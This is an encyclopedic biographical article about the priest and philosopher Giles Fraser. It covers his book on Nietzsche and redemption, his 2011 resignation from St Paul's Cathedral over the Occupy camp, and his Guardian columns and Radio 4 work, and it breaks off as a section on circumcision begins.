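# Giles Fraser: priest, Nietzsche scholar and columnist

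## Education, ordination and the book on Nietzsche, 1964 to 2002

Giles Fraser (born 1964) is a Church of England priest and philosopher. He is best known in Britain for resigning from the senior clergy of St Paul's Cathedral in London in October 2011 over the possible eviction of the Occupy camp, a protest against economic inequality beside the cathedral. He went on to write a weekly column for the Guardian and later for the opinion website UnHerd, and he has long been a regular broadcaster on BBC Radio 4. Before most of this he was a scholar of Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900), the German philosopher who called Christianity the one great curse. In his book on Nietzsche, Fraser argued that the philosopher, despite his hostility to Christianity, never stopped asking a Christian question.

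### Training and titles

Fraser was born in Aldershot, Hampshire, to a Jewish father and a Christian mother. He became a Christian at Uppingham School, a fee-paying school with a Christian foundation. After a degree at Newcastle University, he trained for the priesthood at Ripon College Cuddesdon, an Anglican theological college near Oxford. He was ordained deacon in 1993 and priest a year later. He then served as a curate, an assistant priest in training, at All Saints, Streetly, near Birmingham, and All Saints, Blakenall Heath, in Walsall.

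From there he went to Oxford as chaplain of Wadham College and of the University Church, and later taught philosophy at Wadham. His time at the college is usually dated from 1997 to 2006. The start date fits the end of his curacy at Streetly, but the end date is less certain. He was certainly still a lecturer in 2002, by which time he was also in charge of the parish of Putney in south-west London.

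His later posts have titles that mean little outside the Church of England. A vicar, a team rector or a priest-in-charge may lead a parish or group of parishes, and their daily work is much the same. A team rector heads a team of clergy, and a priest-in-charge runs a parish on the bishop's licence without a vicar's full security of tenure. In a cathedral, the dean presides over the Chapter, the governing body of senior clergy and lay members, and the canon chancellor is one of the senior clergy in residence. According to the University of Sheffield's *Christianity and morality*, the canon chancellor's post at St Paul's covered contemporary ethics and relations with the City of London as a financial centre.

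### The thesis and three ideas behind it

Lancaster University awarded Fraser a doctorate in 1999 for his thesis, "Holy Nietzsche: Experiments in Redemption". Fraser recalls in *Redeeming Nietzsche* (2002) that he did most of the writing as a curate in Walsall, when the benefit to the parish "seemed hard to justify". The theologian Andrew Shanks was his mentor, and Rowan Williams, who became Archbishop of Canterbury at the end of 2002, encouraged the project early on. Routledge published the book with the subtitle *On the Piety of Unbelief*. Its first chapter keeps the title "Holy Nietzsche", and the phrase "experiments in redemption" is central to its argument.

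Following that argument requires knowing three of Nietzsche's ideas. The first is the death of God, by which he meant a change in European culture. Belief in the Christian God had stopped being credible, and the morality and sense of purpose that rested on it had lost their support, though hardly anyone had noticed. In *The Gay Science* (1882), a madman runs into a marketplace crying that he seeks God. The bystanders, who already don't believe in God, find this funny. He tells them that they have killed God, and he is the only one there who is frightened by it.

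Ressentiment, the French word for resentment, was Nietzsche's name for the suppressed anger of people too weak to hit back. In *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887) he argued that this anger had produced a morality. The weak took an imaginary revenge by redescribing strength and pride as evil and their own poverty and meekness as good, and by promising their oppressors an eternity in hell.

Eternal recurrence is easiest to understand as a thought experiment in which a demon tells you that you will live your present life again innumerable times, with every detail the same. You might curse the demon, or you might think you had never heard anything more divine, which would show that you regretted nothing.

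### "How are we saved?"

Fraser starts from the puzzle that Nietzsche comes across as both a ferocious atheist and an oddly devout man. Shortly before his mental collapse, Nietzsche wrote that he feared someone would one day pronounce him holy. Lou Salomé, who knew him well, thought a religious drive governed his whole nature.

Fraser looks for the explanation in Nietzsche's childhood. Nietzsche's father and both grandfathers were Lutheran clergymen, and a cousin worked out that about a fifth of his 98 known male ancestors had been pastors. His father died in 1849. Other children called Nietzsche "the little pastor". He studied theology at the University of Bonn, where he won the preaching prize, before he lost his faith in the mid-1860s.

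The household's religion was Pietism, a movement within Lutheranism that emphasized feeling, good works and a personal relationship with Christ over fine points of doctrine. Drawing on research by Martin Pernet, Fraser traces Pietism's influence on Nietzsche through his mother, the leading families of Naumburg, where he grew up, and Robert Buddensieg, the revivalist schoolteacher who prepared him for confirmation in 1861. That year Nietzsche wrote a poem to Christ about being lost and called back. Fraser argues that a child raised this way first meets God as the one who saves, rather than as a hypothesis to be checked. For such a child, the first question of theology is "How are we saved?", and whether God exists hardly comes up.

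The Pietists drew on Martin Luther, who had rebuilt theology around the human need for rescue and thought philosophical reasoning about God was a form of vanity. For Luther, God shows himself where he looks least like God, on the cross. Fraser points out that "God is dead" was a Christian phrase long before it was an atheist one. In a Lutheran hymn of about 1641, Johannes Rist wrote that God himself lies dead and that by dying he won heaven for humanity. God's death is the means of salvation in the hymn, and Fraser thinks it is in Nietzsche too. *Twilight of the Idols*, from the last year of Nietzsche's working life, supports this reading well. In it Nietzsche wrote that by denying God, and with God our accountability, we redeem the world. Fraser returned to the general idea in a lecture at the University of Sheffield on theologians for whom religion has more to do with salvation than with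 ethics.

This sets Fraser against philosophers such as Richard Schacht, whose large study of Nietzsche treats God's non-existence as the premise for much of Nietzsche's thought. But Nietzsche wrote that finding no God in history or nature "is not what differentiates us", and that the truth of Christianity was irrelevant. Schacht answered such passages by arguing that Nietzsche might care about Christian values and still think God's existence momentous, and that his attack on those values presupposes that there is no God.

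Fraser denies the last step. Ivan Karamazov, in Dostoevsky's novel, rebels against God without disbelieving in him, and the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon declared that God is evil. These examples show that a person can reject the values and still believe in God, but not that Nietzsche did, and Fraser himself calls him unquestionably an atheist. Fraser's remaining claim is that Nietzsche took God's absence as settled and spent his energy on something else. This claim is more modest than it first sounds, but it is enough for the rest of the book.

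### Redemption without God

Fraser reads Nietzsche's main works as successive attempts to design a redemption that would work for people who no longer believe. The earliest, *The Birth of Tragedy* (1872), draws on the German pessimist Arthur Schopenhauer, who held that life is suffering because we live it as separate individuals, in time, always wanting something. He posited a single undivided will beneath appearances. Salvation meant losing the separate self in that unity, briefly through art or more thoroughly through self-denial.

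Nietzsche recast the scheme with two Greek gods. Dionysus, god of wine and frenzy, breaks down the boundaries between people and gives access to reality as it is. Apollo stands for dream, form and individual shape. By Schopenhauer's logic Dionysus should be the saviour, and in the early pages he is. But the reality he reveals is horrible. In Greek legend his companion Silenus taught that the best thing for human beings is never to have been born. So Nietzsche made Apollo the saviour instead, because the truth frees no one and beautiful form makes it bearable. Later he dropped both Apollo and the idea of a real world behind the apparent one. The work of art was now oneself, and a person was to find redemption by giving style to their own character.

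Nietzsche tries to find a position between discovering the truth about life and making it up. Fraser thinks this is ultimately impossible, because if people discover the truth, Silenus is right, and if they make it up, the redemption is a fantasy.

Nietzsche's next attempt grows out of his attack on Christianity in the *Genealogy* and *The Anti-Christ*. He treats Christianity as an illness that persuades people they are worthless so that it can offer them the cure. After the death of God, people still despise themselves and look for another saviour, perhaps nationalism. Nietzsche's alternative is the Übermensch (roughly, "overman"), a figure of great health whom the *Genealogy* presents as the redeeming man of the future.

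Fraser then raises an objection to his own reading, that Nietzsche wanted to be rid of the desire for redemption altogether. On that view the Übermensch is a lapse. The Nietzsche scholars Daniel Conway, Keith Ansell-Pearson and Maudemarie Clark have said in different ways that longing for a better kind of human being repeats the dissatisfaction with life that Nietzsche condemned.

Fraser's reply uses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's distinction between external transcendence, which means escaping the human condition, and internal transcendence, which means going further into it. Her hero is Odysseus, who turns down immortality with the goddess Calypso and sails home to his mortal wife. Fraser says the Bible has plenty of internal transcendence too, as when Israel walks out of slavery in Egypt and Jesus heals the sick. If the Übermensch is a human being restored to health, Nietzsche can want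 redemption and remain loyal to the earth. Fraser admits that the texts support both kinds of transcendence. Zarathustra, the prophet of Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, also teaches that man is something to be overcome, and that he will seem to the Übermensch as the ape seems to man.

For Fraser, eternal recurrence is arguably the high point of these experiments. It deals with the past, which no effort of will can change. In the chapter of *Zarathustra* called "On Redemption", Nietzsche says that only turning every "it was" into "thus I willed it" would deserve to be called redemption. Someone who could want their whole life back, exactly as it had been, would have achieved this without anyone's forgiveness. Fraser sees in this an inverted Lutheranism, a second birth in which people undo, step by step, the process that taught them to hate themselves.

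### Kundera, kitsch and the verdict

In the last three chapters, Fraser examines whether Nietzsche's ideas of redemption work. He wants to judge them by Nietzsche's own demand for courage in the face of suffering, so he asks whether Nietzsche really confronts suffering in them.

Fraser takes one version of the test from Milan Kundera, the Czech novelist whose *The Unbearable Lightness of Being* (1984) opens with a meditation on eternal recurrence. Kitsch normally means sentimental bad art. Kundera extended the word to any picture of the world that leaves out what people find unacceptable about being alive, and he used excrement as his emblem of the unacceptable. Fraser borrows his definition of kitsch, "the absolute denial of shit", for a heading. Kundera's point was primarily theological. If creation is wholly good, excrement is hard to account for, and anyone who wants to affirm existence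 as a whole will be tempted to pretend that this part of it isn't there.

This is awkward for Nietzsche, because he wanted to affirm existence totally. The chapter moves from the decadence of Wagner's operas, which Nietzsche himself had attacked, to a kitsch idea of salvation that Fraser connects with the Nazi Final Solution. It then turns to Nietzsche, whom Fraser accuses of his own "aristocratic kitsch". The seventh chapter, on sacrifice, and the eighth, on the fear of other people, draw on the French theorist of violence René Girard and the American philosopher Stanley Cavell.

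Fraser concludes that all three experiments fail because Nietzsche never grasped the full horror of human suffering. Nietzsche understood suffering as the "comfortably off bourgeoisie" did, and his heroic affirmation looks like the product of an easier age when set against the exterminations of the twentieth century.

This remark is unfair to Nietzsche as a man, since he served as a medical orderly in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 and gave up his university chair in 1879 because he was too ill to teach. It has more force against his philosophy. The suffering he knew how to affirm was largely his own, and a strong-willed writer can turn that kind of suffering into books. It is much harder to see what it would mean to will the murder of somebody else's child, over and over for eternity, or who would be entitled to will it.

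### "Salvation from salvation itself"

In 2008 Fraser put the argument to a bigger audience in seven weekly Guardian columns, which ran from 27 October to 8 December. This was the period of the "new atheism" associated with the biologist Richard Dawkins, and Fraser (2008), in *On the Genealogy of Morals*, recommended Nietzsche as a better opponent of Christianity, one who had tried to understand it.

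The series reduces the book to a paradox, that Nietzsche wants to save people from the idea that they need saving. In the passage quoted in The Rumpus' *Nietzsche and a Reverend Walk into a Blog…* (2009), his target includes both God and any political, moral or environmental cause presented as humanity's salvation. But freeing people from a ruinous belief is also a way of saving them, so Nietzsche offers "salvation from salvation itself".

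Part of this is wordplay. There is no contradiction in treating a patient by weaning them off unnecessary medicine. The difficulty becomes real only if the cure brings in a new redeemer, as Nietzsche seems to do in the *Genealogy* when he promises a man who must come one day. Eternal recurrence raises a similar worry because, as Fraser observes, it restores something like the Last Judgement, with oneself as the only judge.

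The columns also defend Christianity, chiefly with Girard's help. Girard held that violence perpetuates itself because each side answers the other in kind. Forgiveness breaks the cycle, but those who forgive give up the satisfaction of revenge and are left with anger that needs an outlet. Nietzsche was therefore right that Christians harbour ressentiment, which Fraser calls "the collateral damage of forgiveness", but wrong about its source. Fraser adds that Nietzsche could recommend letting the anger out only because he thought of violence as almost a game. Church Life Journal's *René Girard the Last Nietzschean* describes a 1976 essay in which Girard took Nietzsche's relationship with the composer Richard Wagner as evidence of Nietzsche's own ressentiment.

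Fraser's defence covers only Christians who do forgive, and he admits that many do not. He attacks penal substitution, the evangelical doctrine that God punished Jesus in place of humanity, as a theology built on "a holy lynching". He also partly accepts Nietzsche's charge that Christianity took over Plato's fear of change and came to worship an unchanging and therefore dead world. Fraser thinks this fits what the Church became after Rome adopted Christianity, but not the Jewish peasant religion with which it began, since Jesus had never heard of Plato.

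Nietzsche told individuals to become their own authors and tried to be his own father and mother. In a column about loneliness, Fraser argues that Nietzsche cut himself off from the people who might have sustained him. Fraser later made a related complaint against liberalism.

### Objections, and a rival reading

Fraser's publisher quotes Oliver Davies, who recommended the book in the Church Times for its new insights. David van Dusen of the University of Wales was more critical in The Agonist (2009), a journal devoted to Nietzsche. He credited Fraser with being frank about his own faith and refusing to make Nietzsche a secret friend of the Church. He thought the earlier chapters fairly careful but called the polemical ones slovenly. He was harshest about the end of the fifth chapter, where Fraser likens Nietzsche's "Yes" to the roar of the Nazi rallies at Nuremberg. Van Dusen is right about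 that passage, because football matches and revival meetings also draw intoxicated crowds, and a crowd's intensity proves nothing about what it is affirming.

Van Dusen's more serious objection is to the role Fraser gives Pietism. German Pietism took many forms, and van Dusen argues that Fraser never works with a historically sound concept of it. Fraser also pays little attention to theological influences outside the family home, such as the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach or the theologian Franz Overbeck. Reading Nietzsche's last books through his childhood religion needs a justification, and van Dusen finds none. He points instead to a passage in *The Anti-Christ* where the idea of redemption owes nothing to Nietzsche's Lutheran upbringing. Nietzsche wrote there that the Greek philosopher Epicurus fought the cults of guilt and punishment of his day, when to deny immortality was already salvation.

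The book already contains the best reply. R. J. Hollingdale, who translated *Zarathustra*, had matched each of its doctrines with a Lutheran one, pairing love of fate with "thy will be done". Fraser rejected these pairings as far too specific. He argued that Nietzsche kept from Pietism an instinct about which question comes first. Nietzsche himself said that the impressions of childhood "determine us to our inmost depths". Fraser's evidence includes late works as well as schoolboy poems.

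This at least partly answers the complaint about method, but it does little to resolve the problem of Epicurus. Another drawback is that an instinct is harder to test than a doctrine. Schopenhauer is also a problem, because Fraser's own third chapter shows Nietzsche taking a ready-made scheme of salvation from him in adult life. It seems well established that Nietzsche cared about redemption, but the claim that he got this concern from Pietism, though plausible, is much less secure.

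Bruce Ellis Benson, a philosopher at Wheaton College in Illinois, took the claim about Pietism further in *Pious Nietzsche* (2008). He argued that Nietzsche kept the form of his childhood religion, a heartfelt way of life, but changed its object from Christ to Dionysus, whom he pursued through a spiritual discipline centred on music. Benson's Nietzsche remains a man of faith and prayer, unlike Fraser's, who is an atheist with a religious question. Van Dusen objected that Dionysus was a name for what Nietzsche valued, not a god he believed in. This objection damages Benson's reading but does little harm to Fraser's, which requires only that Nietzsche wanted redemption.

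In Christianity Today's *Was Nietzsche Pious?* (2009), the theologian Stephen N. Williams found much of Benson's case cogent but complained that Benson never explained what anyone would lose by declining to call Nietzsche pious. Fraser does have an answer. If Nietzsche was offering a redemption, readers can ask whether it would redeem anybody and compare it with what Christianity offers. Fraser thought that theologians had mostly avoided this comparison, using the parts of Nietzsche that suited them and setting aside the rest, when their first job was to refute him, preferably on his own terms.

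## Putney, St Paul's Cathedral and the resignation over Occupy, 2000 to 2011

Fraser left Oxford in 2000 to become vicar of St Mary's, Putney, in south-west London, and his title changed to team rector in 2004. His first national campaign concerned a priest in his own diocese, Southwark. In 2003 Jeffrey John, a gay and celibate canon of Southwark Cathedral, lost his appointment as Bishop of Reading after conservative Anglicans objected. John had broken no rule, since the Church of England accepted gay clergy if they were celibate.

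### Inclusive Church and the Putney Debates

Friends from Southwark, London and Oxford arranged to meet at St Mary's to discuss the affair and the Church's refusal to have women bishops. So many people asked to come that the organizers turned it into the launch of a petition. They deliberately invited no bishops, according to the press release in *Grassroots Church movement calls for inclusiveness* (2003), a post on the Anglican news site Thinking Anglicans. Barrow (2003), in *Grassroots call for an inclusive C of E*, reported that more than 300 people filled the church on 11 August. Fraser told them that 200 emails had brought 600 replies.

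The petition urged the Church to open the ministries of deacon, priest and bishop to everyone called to them, regardless of sex, race or sexual orientation. Part of Fraser's argument was that conservatives had too easily passed themselves off as the majority. "The church is not full of bigots", he said. Six hundred replies could not show which side had the majority. Simon Butler, an evangelical priest from Streatham who supported the petition, warned the meeting that the campaign would lose much of its effect if people took it for "a stalking horse for liberals".

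Fraser became the first chair of the group, which took the name Inclusive Church. In October 2003, when Anglican leaders from around the world met at Lambeth Palace, the Archbishop of Canterbury's London home, the group held a prayer vigil in the three surrounding parishes. It later gave the archbishop its petition. Fraser had hoped at the launch that the campaign would have "exhausted our need to exist" by the following February, but the Church of England did not consecrate a woman as bishop until 2015. He continued to support the cause in his own parish, inviting Gene Robinson, the openly gay bishop of New Hampshire, to St Mary's in 2008. The archbishop had not invited Robinson to that year's Lambeth Conference of Anglican bishops.

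Fraser also made use of the history of his church, St Mary's. In the autumn of 1647, after defeating Charles I in the Civil War, officers and soldiers of the parliamentary army met there to argue over a new constitution for England. Radicals known as Levellers wanted to give the vote to far more men, on the principle that the poorest man in England "hath a life to live as the greatest he", but Oliver Cromwell and the other commanders refused.

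In 2006 the Guardian asked its readers which neglected radical event in British history most deserved a monument. *Putney Debates Deserves Monument Says Poll* reported that the Putney Debates won, ahead of the Peterloo massacre of 1819, when cavalry charged a crowd in Manchester that was demanding parliamentary reform. A year later St Mary's used lottery money to open a permanent exhibition. The historian Tristram Hunt interviewed politicians such as Tony Benn and scholars such as Quentin Skinner for it. Fraser appeared in a film that the church made for the 360th anniversary of the Debates.

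### The canon chancellor and the City

On 18 May 2009 Downing Street announced that the Queen had approved Fraser's appointment to St Paul's. His main duty was to run the St Paul's Institute, the cathedral's centre for education and debate on ethics, which worked particularly with the City. Richard Chartres, the Bishop of London, called this a "crucial educational task" in the diocese's announcement, which appears in Thinking Anglicans' *Giles Fraser becomes a canon of St Paul's* (2009).

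Fraser later wrote that many people in finance saw no advantage in a public debate about ethics, because the press had already cast them as villains and would use anything they said for more "banker bashing". The Institute's most ambitious work in his time was therefore a confidential survey, meant to mark the 25th anniversary of the Big Bang, the deregulation of London's financial markets in October 1986.

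The polling company ComRes, now called Savanta, questioned 515 financial professionals in London online between 30 August and 12 September 2011. Savanta's *St Paul's Institute Financial Sector Survey* (2011) gives the main results. Three-quarters of respondents agreed that the gap between rich and poor was too great. Pay and bonuses were the most important motive for 64 per cent. Only 14 per cent could identify "My word is my bond" as the motto of the London Stock Exchange.

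Taylor (2011), in *City traders paid too much, says report*, called this a damning portrait and added that 66 per cent of respondents thought City traders were overpaid, while 51 per cent said deregulation led to less ethical behaviour. With a sample of 515, 51 per cent is not statistically distinguishable from an even split. Most respondents also thought their own companies kept high ethical standards, so they seem to have been uneasy about the City as a whole but fairly content with their own part of it.

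The Institute had planned to publish its report on 27 October 2011. By then a protest camp stood outside the cathedral, and the Chapter postponed the report because, a spokesman said, it would not get "the proper debate it deserves". Brady and Merrick (2011) presented this as suppression in *Cover-up at St Paul's*, though they also wrote that the delay had played no part in Fraser's resignation. The Institute published the report on 7 November and stated in its press release that it was unaltered. A delay of eleven days hardly amounts to a cover-up, although the newspaper story may have shortened it.

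In his foreword, Fraser criticized the Church as well as the bankers. He considered the right use of money the Bible's main moral issue and complained that the Church had preferred "to spend its time arguing endlessly about sex", an argument he had taken part in for much of his time at Putney.

### The camp, October 2011

On Saturday 15 October about 3,000 people inspired by the Occupy Wall Street protest in New York marched on the London Stock Exchange. Police kept them out, so they pitched their tents beside St Paul's.

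The next day Fraser asked the police to leave the cathedral. He said he supported people's right to protest peacefully and did not feel the building "needed that sort of protection", according to The Christian Century's *St. Paul's cleric resigns, cathedral supports legal steps to remove protesters* (2011). The remark made him the camp's best-known friend, but he told the Guardian that December that he was "just trying to facilitate access to the cathedral" before a service, in a profile excerpted in Episcopal Café's *Giles Fraser looks back without anger*. The press then treated him as a new Wat Tyler, leader of the Peasants' Revolt of 1381. In 2021 he told Premier Christianity that he had asked both sides to move, hoping that if the police stood aside the protesters would too.

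The camp grew to about 200 tents in its first week. On the evening of Thursday 20 October the dean, Graeme Knowles, discussed it with members of the Chapter. On Friday, after receiving reports from independent health, safety and fire officers, he announced in a statement printed by the New Statesman (2011) that he had "no lawful alternative but to close" the cathedral. St Paul's had not closed since the Second World War. It was reportedly losing up to £20,000 a day.

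On Wednesday 26 October the City of London Corporation, the local authority for the financial district and the owner of most of the land under the tents, said it was considering every option, including court action. The cathedral was preparing to reopen because its staff had dealt with the safety concerns. The Chapter had also voted to take its own legal action, by what Fraser recalled as "the narrowest of margins". He decided that Wednesday that he could not stay, and on Thursday he announced on Twitter that he had resigned.

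The cathedral reopened on Friday 28 October with a lunchtime service. The following Monday Knowles resigned too, saying that his position "was becoming untenable", as Chu reported in *Dean of London cathedral resigns over handling of protests*.

Chartres intervened, meeting the Chapter late that night and again early on Tuesday 1 November. The Chapter then voted unanimously to suspend its legal action, and some of its members went to talk to representatives of the camp. Chartres said that "the alarm bells are ringing all over the world" and that St Paul's had now heard them. The Corporation suspended its own action the same day, but expected the pause to last "days not weeks".

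### Why he resigned

Fraser gave his reason to the Guardian on the day he left, in a statement reproduced by Thinking Anglicans (2011). He believed the Chapter had chosen a course that "could mean there will be violence in the name of the church". He also said he could not face another Dale Farm on the steps of St Paul's. Dale Farm was an unauthorized Travellers' site in Essex, which bailiffs and riot police had cleared the week before. He had watched a video of police in Melbourne forcibly removing Occupy protesters there.

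Fraser objected to the means of removing the camp, and he separated this from his opinion of the protest. In an interview with Alan Rusbridger, the Guardian's editor, he said that his sympathies were not the issue. He would have liked to negotiate, but the cathedral's lawyers had advised that negotiating would imply consent to the camp. The interview's headline was "church cannot answer peaceful protest with violence". Someone who disagreed with the protesters could have resigned for the same reason, though newspapers and many of his admirers often blurred this distinction.

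The legal advice is understandable. People who camp on land without permission are trespassers, but an owner who agrees terms with them may be giving them permission. When the Corporation later sued for possession, its case depended on never having consented to the camp. Even so, the advice looks overcautious in hindsight. The Corporation tried to agree a departure date with the protesters before it went to court, and the judge counted this patience in its favour. The lawyers may have had in mind only talks about how the camp could stay, which are riskier for an owner than talks about when it will leave.

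Fraser could have voted against the legal action and kept his post. In *I'd do it all over again*, he told Cahalan (2011) why he resigned instead. He felt loyalty to his colleagues, but his loyalty to "the reason the cathedral was built in the first place" had to take priority. As a member of the Chapter he would have been party to an eviction, and he could not see how to stay on and still speak his mind in good conscience. He added that his colleagues felt the same loyalty but thought it "ought to be expressed differently".

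### The Chapter's case

On the day he resigned, Fraser wrote on Twitter that it was "completely unfair" to attack his colleagues because they had "acted out of principle just as much as I".

The dean and Chapter had serious reasons. They were responsible for a building that thousands of people visited each week, and their advisers had told them in writing that it was not safe. If they had kept it open and someone had died in a fire, nobody would have accepted sympathy for the protesters as an excuse. The closure was also costing them money, and people who came to pray had to get past a camp.

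Chartres made this case in the Evening Standard. He wrote that it was easy for onlookers to cry "Ignore the lawyers", but naive to expect the Chapter to forget its public liability. He denied that asking the camp to leave peacefully meant siding with Mammon. He thought arguments over tents and trip hazards had almost completely displaced the original subject of corporate greed. If the protesters packed up, he said, he would help organize a debate under the cathedral's dome and invite them to take part.

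Chartres said he had heard of Fraser's resignation "with regret", called him an important voice in the Church and offered to meet him immediately. Andrew Brown, a Guardian columnist, was unimpressed. He pointed out that Fraser ran the Institute whose work on executive pay the bishop had cited earlier that week as a reason for the camp to go home. Brown assumed that Chartres had already known the resignation was coming, but Chartres said he learned of it on Thursday morning.

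The safety argument became much weaker within a week. The cathedral reopened with the camp still outside, and Chartres praised the protesters for "readily complying" with the staff's requests. Cooperation had solved a problem that the dean had thought only closure could solve. Obstruction and nuisance were harder to resolve through cooperation because the camp's presence caused them.

The High Court gave these complaints considerable weight. Mr Justice Lindblom heard the Corporation's claim over five days in December and ruled for it on 18 January 2012. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Summary of Judgment* lists among his reasons the blocked highway, the effects on worshippers' right to practise their religion and on visits to the cathedral, and the nuisance to the Church. He thought these "easily" outweighed the protesters' rights of expression and assembly, and that the Corporation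 "had no sensible choice". The legal database Casemine's page *City of London v. Samede & Ors* gives the fall in visitors and worshippers as 40 per cent.

The ruling supports the Chapter's view of the harm the camp did, but the judge had to decide whether the Corporation could lawfully clear the land, not whether a church should ask for it to be cleared by force, which was Fraser's question.

Conor Gearty, a professor of human-rights law at the London School of Economics, argued in The Tablet's *Not in its backyard* that the cathedral would be primarily responsible for any eviction of the protesters. The cathedral was not a party to the court case, but it supplied evidence, and Gearty wrote that its representatives came to court hoping the protesters would lose. He argued that if the Chapter had taken Fraser's line, the protesters would probably have left by then, as they had always intended.

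That prediction is doubtful. Several of the protesters' own witnesses had told the court that they meant the camp to stay for some time, and none made clear how long. Gearty was more convincing about the cathedral's part in the case, because after November the Chapter was still helping the claimant, though it was no longer suing anyone itself.

### The eviction and Fraser's verdict

The Court of Appeal ruled against the protesters on 22 February 2012, and bailiffs and police cleared the camp soon after midnight on 28 February. Eaton (2012), in *Occupy London*, reported about 20 arrests. The protesters were given five minutes' notice, and most left peacefully. Police kept Fraser away from the site. He called the eviction "a sad day for the church" and said riot police on the cathedral steps were "a terrible sight". The cathedral said it regretted that the camp "had to be removed".

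The eviction was much less violent than Fraser had feared. But in October he had claimed only that there could be violence, and the Church did not bring the case. His resignation probably contributed to that. The dean resigned within four days of him, and the Chapter itself described the dean's resignation as an opportunity to reassess the situation.

Fraser never said he regretted resigning. When the Guardian asked him in December 2011 whether he had resigned too soon, he replied, "No, I had to go." He told Cahalan that two of the nearly 1,000 letters he had received were hostile. He also said that two years of trying to engage the City had achieved less than his resignation.

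By January he was serving six months' notice and still living in the house that came with the job. He told Dugan (2012), in *Giles Fraser*, that he had been interviewed for two prominent Church posts and got neither. He expected to take an inner-London parish instead, and did so at Newington later that year. He also told Dugan that he still cared a great deal for his colleagues. He called the idea that eviction was the only way to engage with the camp "a failure of imagination", and planned to join Christians who would pray between the protesters and the bailiffs. He wrote in his memoir about the personal crisis that followed his resignation.

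Fraser's criticism of the Church became sharper after the court ruled. In a Guardian column at the end of January, *Occupy London's eviction is a failure for the church, not the camp*, Fraser (2012) wrote that the Church's task was to comfort the afflicted and afflict the comfortable. He argued that its "posh bits" had comforted the comfortable and left the afflicted to struggling clergy in poor parishes. The protesters, he said, had kept watch in the cold over an idea of social justice that he found on almost every page of the Bible.

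For the first anniversary of the camp, in October 2012, Fraser returned to the two gods of Nietzsche's *The Birth of Tragedy*. In a column quoted in Episcopal Café's *Fraser column marks anniversary of Occupy London*, he wrote that Occupy had named a "Dionysian truth", the chaos beneath the respectable surface of finance, and that the Church had answered with a "lofty Apollonianism". In his view, the Church saw itself as an honest broker that hosts debates without joining them, so it had little to tell angry people except to calm down and go home. This describes Chartres's offer of a debate under the dome quite well, but it is less accurate about the Chapter, which took a side when it voted to go to court and again when it gave evidence for the Corporation.

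## Guardian columnist and Radio 4 broadcaster, 2012 to 2017

In an interview quoted in HuffPost's *Dr Giles Fraser, Occupy London Supporting Priest, Gets New Job*, Fraser said he had "no plan B whatsoever" after resigning from St Paul's. In April 2012 he became priest-in-charge of St Mary's, Newington, an inner-city parish in south London that includes part of the Elephant and Castle shopping centre. London SE1's *Giles Fraser welcomed to Elephant & Castle parish* describes a full church on the evening the Bishop of Southwark, Christopher Chessun, licensed him. Fraser had already written in the Guardian about the parish's extremes of wealth. Flats in one new tower were on sale for £1.6 million, and the developers of another planned no affordable housing.

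His weekly Guardian column, Loose Canon, began on 20 April and was meant to chronicle life in the parish. He had already been writing a weekly column for the Church Times, an Anglican newspaper, since 2004. Canterbury Press had collected some of his journalism in *Christianity With Attitude* (2007), whose subjects include the morality of war, church committees, giving up smoking and Bratz dolls. He wrote both columns until February 2013, when he left the Church Times with a piece called "Goodbye: I am letting anger drop". That week's Loose Canon was about forgiveness as the refusal of revenge, a theme from his Nietzsche series.

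Penguin's author page for Fraser also lists *How to Believe: Investigating Wittgenstein*, a short introduction to the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951). The Guardian published it as an ebook, titled *Investigating Wittgenstein*, in How to Believe, its series on major thinkers and religious texts. The audiobook is copyright 2013, and a CD edition dates from 2017. The bookseller Blackwell's no longer sells the ebook.

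### Thought for the Day and The Moral Maze

Fraser was contributing to Thought for the Day before he went to St Paul's. The slot is a religious talk of under three minutes, broadcast at about 7.45 in the morning during Radio 4's main news programme. In *Thinking about Thought for the Day*, the Anglican bishop Nick Baines says that contributors write a topical script the day before and the BBC checks it. If the news changes overnight, they may have to write another one quickly. Baines says the purpose is to look at the world through a religious lens, not to make converts.

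On Wednesday 26 September 2012 Fraser began his Thought for the Day talk with a BBC poll about Rowan Williams, who was about to retire as Archbishop of Canterbury. In it, 46 per cent agreed that Williams had helped the Church of England stay relevant, and 27 per cent disagreed. Fraser asked whether relevance was worth having, and compared a Church that chases it to the "achingly trendy schoolteacher" who pretends to be one of the kids. A listener who often disagreed with him liked the talk enough to post the text online, under the title *Possibly the best TFTD* (2012).

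In 2017 some of the news programme's presenters called the slot boring. Fraser replied that it was "two minutes and 40 seconds of God-talk in a three-hour radio programme", and that the racing tips often took as long. This is a fair reply to people who think there is too much religion on the radio, but it does not address humanist groups' complaint to the BBC in 2002 that only religious speakers may give the talk.

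*The Moral Maze* is a live 45-minute debate on BBC Radio 4. Four panellists state their positions on a moral question in the news, then cross-examine expert witnesses one at a time. Each panellist has a few minutes with each witness and no script. The edition of 19 February 2014, broadcast after a winter of floods, was about science and morality. Fraser said he was happy with the findings of modern science, including evolution, but objected when scientists delivered their conclusions like the pronouncements of "medieval cardinals".

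He then questioned James Panton, a politics lecturer who thought politicians were using science to avoid moral argument. Fraser agreed, but pressed him on the danger that people who heard an attack on "scientism", the use of science to settle questions outside its competence, might take it as an excuse to refuse the MMR vaccine. Fraser mistakenly said "MMR virus", and the presenter, Michael Buerk, congratulated him on his scientific literacy. Panton answered that scientists should police their own territory. Fraser doubted that they could, since even his face cream was sold as scientifically proven to reduce wrinkles.

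The conservative columnist Melanie Phillips recalls in *How Giles Fraser got under my skin* that she and Fraser had "spectacular bust-ups" over Israel on the programme, but often joined forces against "the brutal utilitarians of both left and right".

Fraser continued to broadcast after his Guardian column ended. He was still on the Moral Maze panel in 2025, and that January he presented an episode of Beyond Belief, Radio 4's religious discussion programme, on whether God has a sense of humour. Church Times' *Radio review* (2025) criticized him for not challenging two guests who saw no evidence that God has one, even though the Bible is full of comedy.

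### Circumcision and the child's choice

Fraser's best-known Guardian columns deal in different ways with how much of a person's life should be a matter of choice. In 2012 a court in Cologne considered the case of a Muslim doctor who had circumcised a boy with the parents' consent. It ruled that circumcising boys for religious reasons was criminal bodily harm and conflicted with their interest in choosing their own religion later.

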